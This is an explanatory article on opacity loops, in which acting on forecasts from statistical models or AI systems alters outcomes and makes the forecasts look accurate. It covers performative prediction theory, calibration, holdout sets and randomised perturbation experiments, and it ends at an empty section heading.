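# Opacity loops in prediction systems that act on their own forecasts

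## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome and hides the evidence

An opacity loop is a cycle in which people or machines act on a forecast, the action changes the outcome, and people take the changed outcome as proof that the forecast was good. As the forecasting system's record appears to improve, overseers give it more authority, and fewer cases remain in which anyone could check it. The forecasts may come from a statistical model, an artificial intelligence system or a human expert. The loop only requires someone to treat a person, a price or a place differently because of them. "Opacity loop" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established technical term, and researchers have studied the loop's parts under many other names.

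### An invented lender

Suppose a lender would see 5% of its borrowers default if it ignored its forecasts and charged everyone the same low rate. In fact it sets interest by forecast risk, and a dearer loan is harder to repay. Each extra percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point of actual default:

R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p

Here p is the forecast and R(p) is the share of borrowers who default after the lender acts on it. R is a response function, a rule that gives the outcome of announcing or acting on a particular forecast.

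The lender's analysts start with records from the flat-rate period and forecast that 5% of borrowers will default. The lender prices its loans accordingly, and 7.5% default. The analysts conclude that they were too optimistic and raise the forecast to 7.5%. Interest rates go up, and 8.75% default. After the next revision, 9.375% default. Each revision halves the remaining gap, and the forecast settles at 10%, the solution of p = 0.05 + 0.5p. From then on the forecast is exactly right, although the lender's pricing causes half of the defaults. A forecast that equals the outcome it brings about is self-consistent, and mathematicians call it a fixed point.

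Suppose a rival lender has riskier borrowers, 10% of whom default at any interest rate. It forecasts 10% and observes 10%, so its records look the same as the original lender's. The original lender could halve its defaults by going back to the flat rate, while the rival could not reduce its defaults by changing its rate. An auditor could not tell the two lenders apart from further years of records at 10%. Even the original lender's early forecast revisions would not settle the question, since an analyst could read the rise from 5% to 10% as the lender catching up with a worsening economy. Loans made at an interest rate that doesn't depend on the forecast would distinguish the two cases, but neither lender makes any.

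The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the mechanism is a standard worry. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter their own targets, opens with the same chain of events: a bank's model rates an applicant as high risk, the bank charges more, and the extra burden helps cause the default. Researchers in this field call a prediction's causal effect on its target "performativity".

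Acting on a forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. A high score triggers follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home. These forecasts are self-defeating, unlike the lender's self-fulfilling ones. When a flagged patient stays well, the hospital's records don't show whether the care prevented a return or the patient was never at risk.

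### How the loop closes

A single round of feedback leaves one misleading result. The loop arises when people respond to that result by relying on the system more. In the lender's case the full cycle has seven steps:

1. The system forecasts a default risk.
2. The lender acts on the forecast by setting a higher rate.
3. The higher rate changes the outcome: some borrowers default who would have repaid a cheaper loan.
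4. The defaults match the forecast, so the lender's quality check, which compares the two, finds nothing wrong.
5. Loan officers defer to the forecasts more and overrule them less.
6. Managers delegate more decisions to the system, such as credit limits and outright refusals.
7. Fewer loans remain whose terms owe nothing to the forecast, so there is less independent evidence against which to check the next one.

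Acting on a forecast can make it seem accurate even if it was worthless to begin with. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, by the philosophers King and Mertens, illustrates this with a story about three police captains. A software bug turns a city's daily forecasts of crime hotspots into random noise for a month. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, and the forecasts seem to come true. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. She finds no match between the forecasts and crime, and starts asking questions. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so little crime is recorded there, and she too notices that something is wrong. Only Captain Deployment ends the month with more faith in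 the random forecasts, a situation King and Mertens call "errors without error signals".

The lender's defaults really happened, but in Captain Deployment's precinct the amount of crime may not have changed, only the amount that police recorded. A forecast can therefore fulfil itself by changing what is recorded as well as by changing what happens, and an overseer who relies on the official figures will not see the difference.

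King and Mertens regard self-fulfilling forecasts as the special danger, because a self-defeating forecast at least turns out false and gets noticed. That seems right for Captain Avoidance but is less clear for the hospital, where managers may count every flagged patient who stays well as a success of the programme. False alarms would then improve the record, and the error signal would disappear as it did for Captain Deployment.

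The loop can strengthen in two ways. In what King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop, the forecasts stay the same but the user trusts them more. In an outcome feedback loop, the altered outcomes go back into the data the system uses to make its next forecasts, so the forecasts change too, as the lender's did when they rose from 5% to 10%. A separate mathematical theory covers when such retraining stabilizes and when it diverges.

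Growing trust in the forecast can also do damage that the accuracy figures don't show. Suppose that as the lender's staff defer more to the forecast, they let it move the interest rate further, so defaults respond to it more strongly. The table shows where the forecast settles for four strengths of response. The borrowers are the same in each case, and 5% of them would default under a flat rate.

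| Rise in defaults per point of forecast risk | Forecast once settled | Actual defaults | Share of defaults due to the pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | none |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 6.7% | a quarter |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | half |
| 0.75 | 20% | 20% | three quarters |

The forecast error is zero in every row. A board that watched only that error would see a flawless system throughout, while defaults quadrupled.

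Sociologists noticed the link between reputation and self-fulfilling predictions well before machine learning. Richard Henshel described it as a "prestige loop", and Aligica (2009) traces the history of this idea in *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops*. An election forecaster known for accuracy sways donors, volunteers and voters towards the predicted winner. The forecast comes true, the forecaster's reputation grows, and the next forecast sways more people. However, prestige does not always help a prediction come true. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, observes that an iceberg does not respond to a captain's warning and markets rarely respond to one investment manager, but many people react to a market prophet with a good record, especially one who backs the prediction with money. Their reaction may then negate the prediction.

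"Prestige loop" covers the part of the cycle that runs from apparent success to deference, and other parts have other names. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter on the sociology of the subject, Biggs (2009) lists "Oedipus effect", "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity" as rediscoveries or renamings of a single idea. Philosophers of science write about reflexive predictions, and computer scientists about feedback loops, concept drift and performative drift. These literatures overlap less than their subjects do. Fybish and Susnjak searched for work on performative prediction from 2019 onwards and ended with 84 publications, so their search left out Henshel and everyone before him.

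### Whether a public forecast can be right

The oldest question in this research is whether a forecast that people react to can be correct. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that in economics it could not, at least with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarizes his argument that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, and so on without end. A forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction faces the same regress, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast.

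Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that prompts behaviour that makes it true. His example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. By contrast, astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not change its course. Merton called the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "reign of error", because the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

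Merton's main example concerned race rather than banking. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so many did break strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Merton argued that the unionists had cause and effect backwards, and he pointed to industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers and strikebreaking by them had virtually disappeared. Although this was a historical comparison rather than an experiment, it included cases where unions had stopped acting on the forecast, which the original record lacked.

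Grunberg and Modigliani formally answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon, who was thinking about election polls, did so independently the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which may. (A credit score that the borrower never sees is still public in this sense if the bank acts on it.) They showed that a public prediction can be correct despite its influence, and that a correct one exists whenever the outcome is bounded and the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

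Simon's argument that a self-consistent forecast exists, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce, can be drawn on a square graph. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the outcome, both from 0 to 100%. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the outcome that would follow each forecast. It starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, because the outcome cannot be below 0%, and ends on the right edge at or below the diagonal, because the outcome cannot exceed 100%. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. The lender's line starts at 5% on the left edge, ends at 55% on the right and crosses the diagonal at 10%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once. A curve may also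 touch the diagonal more than once, in which case something else has to determine which self-consistent forecast comes true.

This ends the regress, since there is a forecast that stays the same when corrected for people's reaction to it. But to find it, the forecaster has to know the response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too quick to conclude that the major difficulties of public prediction are just those of private prediction. In the table above, 10% is correct for one degree of deference and wrong for the other three.

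*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster who aims only at accuracy, but is unsure how strongly a decision-maker will react, will generally issue a biased forecast. In the lender example, suppose the strength of the response averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A forecast of 10% is then unbiased, but a forecast of 8% has a smaller expected squared error, even though the average outcome after it is 9%. The lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, so uncertainty about the reaction's strength adds less to the error.

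Other critics challenged the theorem or its scope. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation* disputes Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

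Continuity is also a restriction in practice, because institutions often act on thresholds. Suppose the lender sends a debt counsellor to every group of borrowers with a forecast above 8%, and that 4% of a group default with the counsellor's help and 12% without it. Any forecast up to 8% then leads to a default rate of 12%, and any higher forecast leads to 4%, so no forecast matches the resulting rate.

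Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the lender tosses a coin between 8% and 8.01%, the forecasts average about 8% and so do the defaults. Perdomo proved that a system can always efficiently learn forecasts that match outcomes on average within each of a chosen collection of groups and tests. This holds however outcomes respond to the forecasts, provided the outcomes are bounded. The match is a form of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Individual forecasts can still be wrong. In the coin-toss example, every forecast misses by about four points, and a test that treats 8% and 8.01% as practically the same number will not detect the error.

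Perdomo adds that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so that they do no better than predicting the average for everyone. To someone who has only the data, he writes, such a system appears to have had no influence on events and is "just a great predictor." Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point when they compare self-consistent models to echo chambers. The data such a model generates never contradict it, even when a different model, with different effects, would have made smaller errors.

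In answer to Morgenstern, public forecasts can often be right, but their accuracy is then weaker evidence for the theory behind them. How much weaker depends on the reaction to the forecast. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above one supports the hypothesis, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of one is no evidence either way. If announcing a forecast guarantees the outcome, the outcome is certain whether or not the theory is true, so the ratio is one. The two lenders are in the same position. "These borrowers are risky at any price" and "our prices cause half the defaults" both imply 10%, so observing 10% doesn't support one over the other.

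When people react less strongly to a forecast, the effect on the evidence varies. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and on that basis she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false, a ratio of 3. If she announces the prediction over a loudspeaker and this persuades B to vote for X, then X is certain to win when the hypothesis is true and has an even chance when it is false, so the ratio falls to 2. Her success is still evidence for the hypothesis, but weaker evidence than if she had kept quiet. In Kopec's other versions, the ratio drops to 3/4, so that a fulfilled prediction counts against the hypothesis, or rises to 4. An overseer who knows only that feedback exists therefore can't tell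 how far to discount a good record, or whether to discount it at all. That depends on the response function, which can't be inferred from the record of fulfilled forecasts.

### What an overseer may be unable to see

In discussions of automated decisions, "opacity" usually means not knowing how a model works internally. The loop involves that kind of ignorance and two others, and the three are easy to confuse.

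Machine learning is good at finding patterns, but explaining their causes is secondary, so an overseer often has no explanation to inspect and relies on the system's track record instead. King and Mertens point out that in a complicated setting, carefully comparing forecasts with outcomes may be the best quality control available, but self-fulfilling forecasts make that comparison unreliable.

The records also do not show what would have happened without the action. When ten of the lender's hundred borrowers default, five do so because of the interest rate they were charged, but the files do not show which five. Even an engineer who understood every line of the scoring model could not identify them, because the code does not show how borrowers respond to interest rates.

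The institution's handling of the forecasts also matters. Somebody decided that the score should set the rate. Loan officers may or may not be free to overrule it, or still have the skill to, and the defaults may or may not go back into the data for the next model. King and Mertens note how easily both forecasters and lenders can avoid responsibility. If a score helps to cause a default, the forecasters can say that they only predict, and the lender can say that it relied on the prediction. King and Mertens also quote a management article that recommends keeping statisticians and software developers apart from the managers who use their results, which makes it unlikely that either group will notice the feedback.

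Progress on one of these gaps does not close the others. A lender could publish its full scoring formula and still not know how many defaults it causes. It could measure that number precisely with an experiment on interest rates and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular applicant a certain score. It could also have both the formula and the experimental results while its loan officers keep accepting the model's output without consulting either.

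## The view that the feedback can be measured and corrected

Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers treat the missing evidence as an estimation problem. In their view, a forecast is like a drug: it affects the people who receive it, and researchers can measure the effect by varying the dose at random. An organisation that knows the size of the effect can train its next model on data that the old model did not distort, or pick the model whose consequences it prefers. Part of the case is a mathematical analysis of what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model helped to cause. The rest concerns experiments on live systems, which always have drawbacks and sometimes cannot be run.

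### Stable models and optimal models

The lender's response function turned one number into another, but a deployed model gives different people different forecasts, and people may change their features as well as the outcome. For example, loan applicants who learn what a model rewards may close a credit line before they apply. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed, allows for this. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a person's features into a forecast. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the whole population of features and outcomes that would appear if the model with parameters θ were in use.

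They judge a model by its performative risk, the average error it makes on the population it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over the cases z in D(θ)

Here z is a single case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong forecast, such as the squared error. In ordinary machine learning θ affects only the loss, but here it also affects the cases.

When a model changes the population it predicts, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is stable if no other model has a smaller average loss on the population that the stable model produces. Retraining a stable model on that population returns the same model, so stability extends the idea of a self-consistent forecast. A model is optimal if it has the smallest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the population that it would produce.

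Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin example to distinguish the two. Suppose that if nobody acted on forecasts, the event would happen in 70% of type A cases and 30% of type B cases. Acting on a forecast moves the frequency further from 50%, by a fifth of the forecast's own distance from 50%. Their formulas then give the following results for type A (type B is the mirror image).

| Model | Forecast for type A | Actual frequency | Average squared error |
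|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, while the optimal one exaggerates by almost seven points. The exaggeration reduces squared error because it moves the events' probabilities further from even, which makes each event easier to predict. An overseer who checked only whether forecasts matched frequencies would prefer the stable model, but one who checked only squared error would prefer the optimal model, which has more influence on the events it predicts.

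### When retraining settles down

Retraining, in this theory, means repeatedly choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the population that the previous parameters produced. The main theorem of the 2020 paper is that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols measure different things:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters change by some distance, the population moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement between populations is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of earth into another, counting the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels.
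- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss tells a training procedure which way to adjust the parameters, and β limits how much that slope can change when the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. Plotted against the parameters, the loss must form a bowl, and γ is the least curvature the bowl may have.

A change in the data tilts the bowl and moves its lowest point. A larger β allows more tilt, and a larger γ limits how far the lowest point moves. If the last retraining moved the parameters by one unit, the population moves by at most ε, and the next retraining moves the parameters by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below one, the moves shrink toward zero with each round. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the lender's case, a one-point change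 moved the outcome by half a point, so each revision halved the gap.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example of retraining at and beyond the limit. In its simplest version, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and each retraining sets θ to the last outcome. With ε = 0.5 and a start at zero, θ goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. With ε = 1, it goes to 1, 2, 3 and keeps rising without end, because no stable model exists. With ε = 1.5, it goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1, and the steps keep growing.

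The result also depends on its other conditions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss, which has no curvature, where retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback is. But the result is strong when its conditions hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates it as repeated retraining "overcomes performativity and strategic behavior".

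Two things restrict what an overseer can conclude from the theorem. The first evidence for it outside the mathematics was a simulation in which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues combined real credit records with a formula for how borrowers would react. The simulation therefore could not show how large ε is for any real lender. The basic theory also assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same population. In an opacity loop, growing deference strengthens the response, so ε can start below the limit and later exceed it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions in which the population changes over time or loses trust after bad forecasts, but the basic theorem covers neither case.

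### Settling down in the wrong place

Convergence is of little use if the stable model is a bad one. The 2020 paper offers some reassurance by showing that the parameters of a stable model and an optimal model differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how steeply the loss changes with the data. When feedback is weak, ε is small, so the two models are close.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to a bad model when feedback is stronger. In its counterexample, the outcome is εθ and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the outcome (taking β and γ as 1). Suppose ε is 0.75 and θ ranges from −10 to 10. The best response to any outcome is to set θ equal to it, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the process converges to zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable point and −25 at either end of the range, and lower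 is better. Each round of retraining improves the fit to the current data, yet the process converges to the worst model available. In this example, that happens whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, which is within the range where the theorem guarantees convergence.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is below half of γ/β and the populations that different models produce blend in a sufficiently regular way. A search by trial deployments can then find the lowest point. They recommend estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model that does best under the estimate. Unlike plain retraining, which only responds to reactions after they occur, this approach requires the forecaster to anticipate them.

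Stability is also much easier to verify than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is a property of one model. Researchers can check it by collecting data while the model is running, retraining, and seeing whether they get the same model. Optimality is a claim about every alternative, each judged on a population that nobody has seen. Researchers can narrow the search without deploying every model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that scores an untried model on current data and allows a margin either way for how far deployment could shift the population. If the score is 0.20 and the margin is 0.03, the model's risk after deployment is between 0.17 and 0.23, so there is no reason to try it when another model has already achieved 0.15. But the margin depends on ε, so researchers still have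 to know how strong the feedback is.

### Learning, steering and the power to steer

A forecaster can reduce performative risk in two ways. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the population that φ produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the replacement like this:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

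The first term is the loss under present conditions. Reducing it is learning, the traditional focus of machine learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss that comes from moving the population, and making it negative is steering.

In the coin example, suppose the stable model is in use and an analyst proposes the exaggerating one. On current records, the exaggerating model has a loss of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, so a test on past data would reject it. After deployment its loss would be 0.183, because steering contributes −0.011. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any model. An overseer who can measure a proposed model's loss both on current records and after deployment can use the equation to tell how much of an apparent improvement came from understanding the world and how much from changing it.

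Some forecasters cannot steer the people they make predictions about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could make to people's data by any action in a chosen set. The change for each person is the distance between their current data and the data that would have resulted from the action. A firm with no performative power gains nothing by steering and can only learn from the data. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer interchangeable services have none.

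*Performative Power* (2022) includes an estimate from real data. An earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first causes 0.0048 extra clicks each time it appears. Advertisements in the second position get about 0.0233 clicks per appearance, so the search engine can raise an advertisement's clicks by about 21% by moving it up one place. This is a lower bound on the firm's influence over clicks, since it can do more than swap two positions.

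The measure helps an overseer decide which records to distrust. If a forecaster has almost no power over an outcome, its record on that outcome is ordinary evidence. But the result depends on which actions and outcomes the overseer includes, and a firm with little power over clicks might have a great deal of power over an outcome nobody measured.

### Perfect calibration and the largest possible error

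Demanding strict calibration may not be enough for a defender of the statistical view to avoid these problems. The demand seems reasonable because Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can always achieve calibration, however people respond. But the same paper provides the strongest objection, a case in which a predictor passes every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast and still has essentially the worst performative risk possible.

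The case involves a single yes-or-no event and no information about individuals. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can be right, so the predictor tosses a fair coin, as the lender did, to choose between forecasts of 50% and 50.01%. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.01% of the time after the higher one, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.005%.

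A more demanding test gives different weights to different forecasts, to catch errors that cancel in the plain average. Let c(p) be the weight on forecast p. The weighted error is then

0.005 × [c(50%) − c(50.01%)]

If the weight varies continuously, it is nearly the same at two such close forecasts, so the bracket is almost zero and approaches zero as the forecasts move closer together.

| Forecast | How often the event happens | Gap between forecast and frequency | Average squared error |
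|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1% | 1 point | 0.01 |
| Coin toss between 50% and 50.01% | 50% | none on average | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 99% | 1 point | 0.01 |

The calibrated predictor has 25 times the error of two predictors that are never calibrated. Its forecasts keep the event's probability at one half, where the event is hardest to predict, and the resulting data then match the forecasts. Perdomo proved in the same paper that predictors that pass a rich enough set of calibration tests are stable. Calibration therefore gives the forecaster only stability, and Miller and colleagues had already shown how bad a stable model can be.

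The construction refutes the general claim that a clean calibration record rules out a bad equilibrium, but it is arguably extreme. The forecast alone can move the event from almost never happening to almost always happening, which few real forecasts can do. The outcome also moves one point for each point of forecast, which is exactly where the retraining theorem stops applying. With weaker feedback, the damage would be smaller.

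Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. The table shows why accuracy cannot guide that steering. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but if the event is a pupil dropping out of school, one nearly eliminates dropouts and the other makes nearly every pupil drop out. Perdomo notes that the loss can include a preference for particular outcomes, but someone has to choose that preference, and the choice is not a statistical question. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute on this point. On what the philosopher Khosrowi calls the appraisal view, the influence of forecasts can be a good thing, while on the mitigation view, modellers should counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory because the first lets values shape models in ways that make them less credible, and the second may throw away real benefits.

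### Two alarms with the same record

Preventing a predicted event removes the evidence of whether the prediction was right. Suppose two fraud alarms each flag 100 payments, and staff block every flagged payment, which always prevents the fraud. Without blocking, 90 of the payments flagged by the first alarm would have ended in fraud, and none of those flagged by the second. Both records show 100 alarms and no fraud, so no analysis of those records can tell which alarm is accurate.

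Now suppose staff choose ten flagged cases at random from each alarm and don't intervene in them. About nine events follow for the accurate alarm and none for the useless one. The experiment immediately shows which alarm is accurate, but it allows about nine events that staff could have stopped.

This comparison needs fewer than ten cases. If staff left alone two of the cases flagged by the accurate alarm, the chance of seeing no event would be below 1%. Distinguishing a less accurate alarm from a useless one takes more cases. With an alarm that was right 20% of the time, staff would still see no events in ten cases about one time in ten, so ten cases without an event do not prove an alarm useless. The next table shows how many cases staff must leave alone to have at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, for alarms of different accuracy, assuming the cases are drawn from a large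 number of flagged cases.

| Share of alarms that are right | Cases to leave alone | Events to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 |

As the event becomes rarer, the number of cases needed rises steeply, but the expected number of events levels off at three. Learning that a rarely correct alarm is not useless therefore means accepting about three expected events. That harm is trivial for declined payments or missed marketing calls but very serious for deaths, and nobody could accept even one event that would destroy a city.

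The example also assumes, often too pessimistically, that blocking a case destroys all evidence about it. An investigator can phone the owner of a blocked account, and an engineer can take apart an engine part that was removed because of an alarm. When inspection shows what was about to happen, it takes fewer resources than any experiment. Inspection fails when the event depended on a choice that somebody had not yet made.

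### Holdouts

An organisation can keep a permanent holdout, a random set of cases whose forecasts it records or later computes but does not act on. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) recommends this for medical risk scores, because retraining on the records of treated patients can mislead. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would fall seriously ill without treatment, and treatment cuts that to 10%. A model flags the group, doctors treat it, and 10% fall ill. A model retrained on those records would put the group's risk at 10%. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 30% fall ill again. A 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration would have let companies update medical models as long as they monitored performance, and the same paper criticised it as potentially seriously flawed for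 this reason.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes how a clinical holdout would work. Patients in the holdout have access to the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors do not see the score. Analysts retrain the model on these patients only, so it keeps predicting risk under ordinary care. Because patients are assigned to the holdout at random, comparing the two groups also shows how the score affects patients, as a clinical trial would. This kind of holdout is milder than leaving a flagged case alone because doctors still use their own judgement, but for the same reason it does not measure the risk under no care at all.

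How large should the holdout be? Too large, and many people miss the benefit of the score. Too small, and the next model is poor for everybody else. Suppose a hospital system has 10,000 patients, each patient in the holdout loses one unit of benefit, and each of the others loses 25/n units because a model trained on n patients makes mistakes. The total loss is

n + (10,000 − n) × 25/n

The total loss is smallest, at 975 units, when n is 500. A holdout of 900 raises it to 1,153 units, and a holdout of 100 raises it to 2,575, although both miss the best size by 400. For a more general setting, *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also recommends erring on the large side, because the loss from an oversized holdout grows at most in proportion to its size, while the loss from an undersized one can grow faster. In the invented example, the best size also grows only with the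 square root of the population. A system with a million patients would need a holdout of 5,000, or 0.5% instead of 5%, so large systems can get this evidence with a lower burden per person.

The paper urges organisations to plan their updates before they deploy a model. There is an ethical reason for this as well as a statistical one. Before deployment, nobody knows whether the score helps, so withholding it from some patients deprives them of nothing proven. After several apparently successful years, doctors will believe that it helps, and a proposal to withhold it will look like a proposal to harm people. Their belief is unfounded if the loop produced the apparent success, but nobody can show this without withholding the score from some patients.

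The objection is sometimes right. If a trial has shown that acting on an alarm saves lives, leaving cases alone to keep a model up to date sacrifices identifiable people to benefit later ones. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* treats the randomised comparison as similar to a clinical trial. Trials have consent procedures and rules for stopping early that an ordinary software team does not have.

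In other settings a holdout is impossible because the forecast cannot be kept from part of the population, as when a central bank publishes an inflation forecast. Even in a hospital, doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn how the model tends to score patients and apply this to the rest, so the holdout slowly stops being independent.

### Small random changes to the output

A gentler experiment leaves the system running for everyone and perturbs its forecasts slightly. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed the method at Stanford and Google in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2014. Their motivating example is a search engine that predicts which results are "newsy" and features them. People click more on featured results, and the extra clicks raise the model's estimate of how newsy those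 results are. In a large company, many models use one another's outputs, so engineers cannot list every path by which a prediction might feed back into the model that made it.

To measure the feedback, engineers add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it and keep a record of the number. In the next period, they check whether the model's new predictions are related to the old random numbers. Because the numbers are random, nothing else can have influenced them, so any relationship must have passed through the published predictions. If adding 0.1 to today's prediction raises tomorrow's by 0.03 on average, the feedback slope is 0.3.

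Logged predictions alone usually don't let an analyst compare similar cases that received different scores, because a model that always gives identical cases identical scores never produces such pairs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which logs are enough, for instance when the model's output was suitably randomised or took only a few distinct values. If the score is continuous and has no randomness, the logs may not be enough.

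The standard error of the feedback estimate, the typical size of its error due to chance, is the natural variability of the next prediction divided by the product of the size of the added noise and the square root of the number of cases. With 100,000 cases, natural variability of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.006. Cutting the noise to a quarter of that size makes the estimate four times less precise, and restoring the precision would take sixteen times as many cases. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) states that adding more noise makes the estimate of feedback more precise but the published predictions worse.

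The evidence that the method works is encouraging but indirect. Wager and colleagues tested it on a classifier that was in use in a search engine and about to be connected to other predictive systems. They simulated feedback in logged data, on the order of 100,000 points, using about half a dozen rules deliberately chosen to break the method's assumptions. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape. This is a fair test of the statistics, but it doesn't show how much feedback the real system had.

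The method misses some feedback. It detects only differences between the effects of higher and lower predictions, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same for every prediction, and Wager and colleagues had to set the average feedback to zero by convention. For example, if being scored alarms all borrowers equally, whatever their score, analysts cannot detect that effect by making small changes to the score. Analysts must also extrapolate from the effects of small changes to estimate what would happen if the system were off. Finally, the method tracks the model's later predictions, which do not necessarily change when the real outcome does.

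*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests directly for an effect on outcomes. The experimenter assigns predictions at random, rather than nudging them, and uses a standard statistical test to compare the outcomes. Suppose 200 similar people are randomly labeled "high risk" or "low risk", 100 of each, and the predicted event then happens to 30 of the high-risk group and 15 of the low-risk group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in ninety such experiments, so the labels probably had an effect. Random assignment matters because ordinary predictions depend on a person's features, so people with high scores usually do worse than people with low scores even if the scores have no influence.

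The ethical harm of adding noise depends on how people use the output. Slight noise in the order of search results does little harm. A random label could affect a patient's treatment or a defendant's liberty, even though its issuer knows it is meaningless. Even slight noise can have this effect when an institution acts on a threshold. If a score of 70 triggers an investigation, adding two points to a score of 69 causes someone to be investigated for the sake of the experiment. Rare events limit the use of noise as they limit holdouts, because the outcome test needs enough events to compare. A forecaster who issues one high-stakes warning a decade has too few cases to average out the noise.

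### Forecasts of what would happen without intervention

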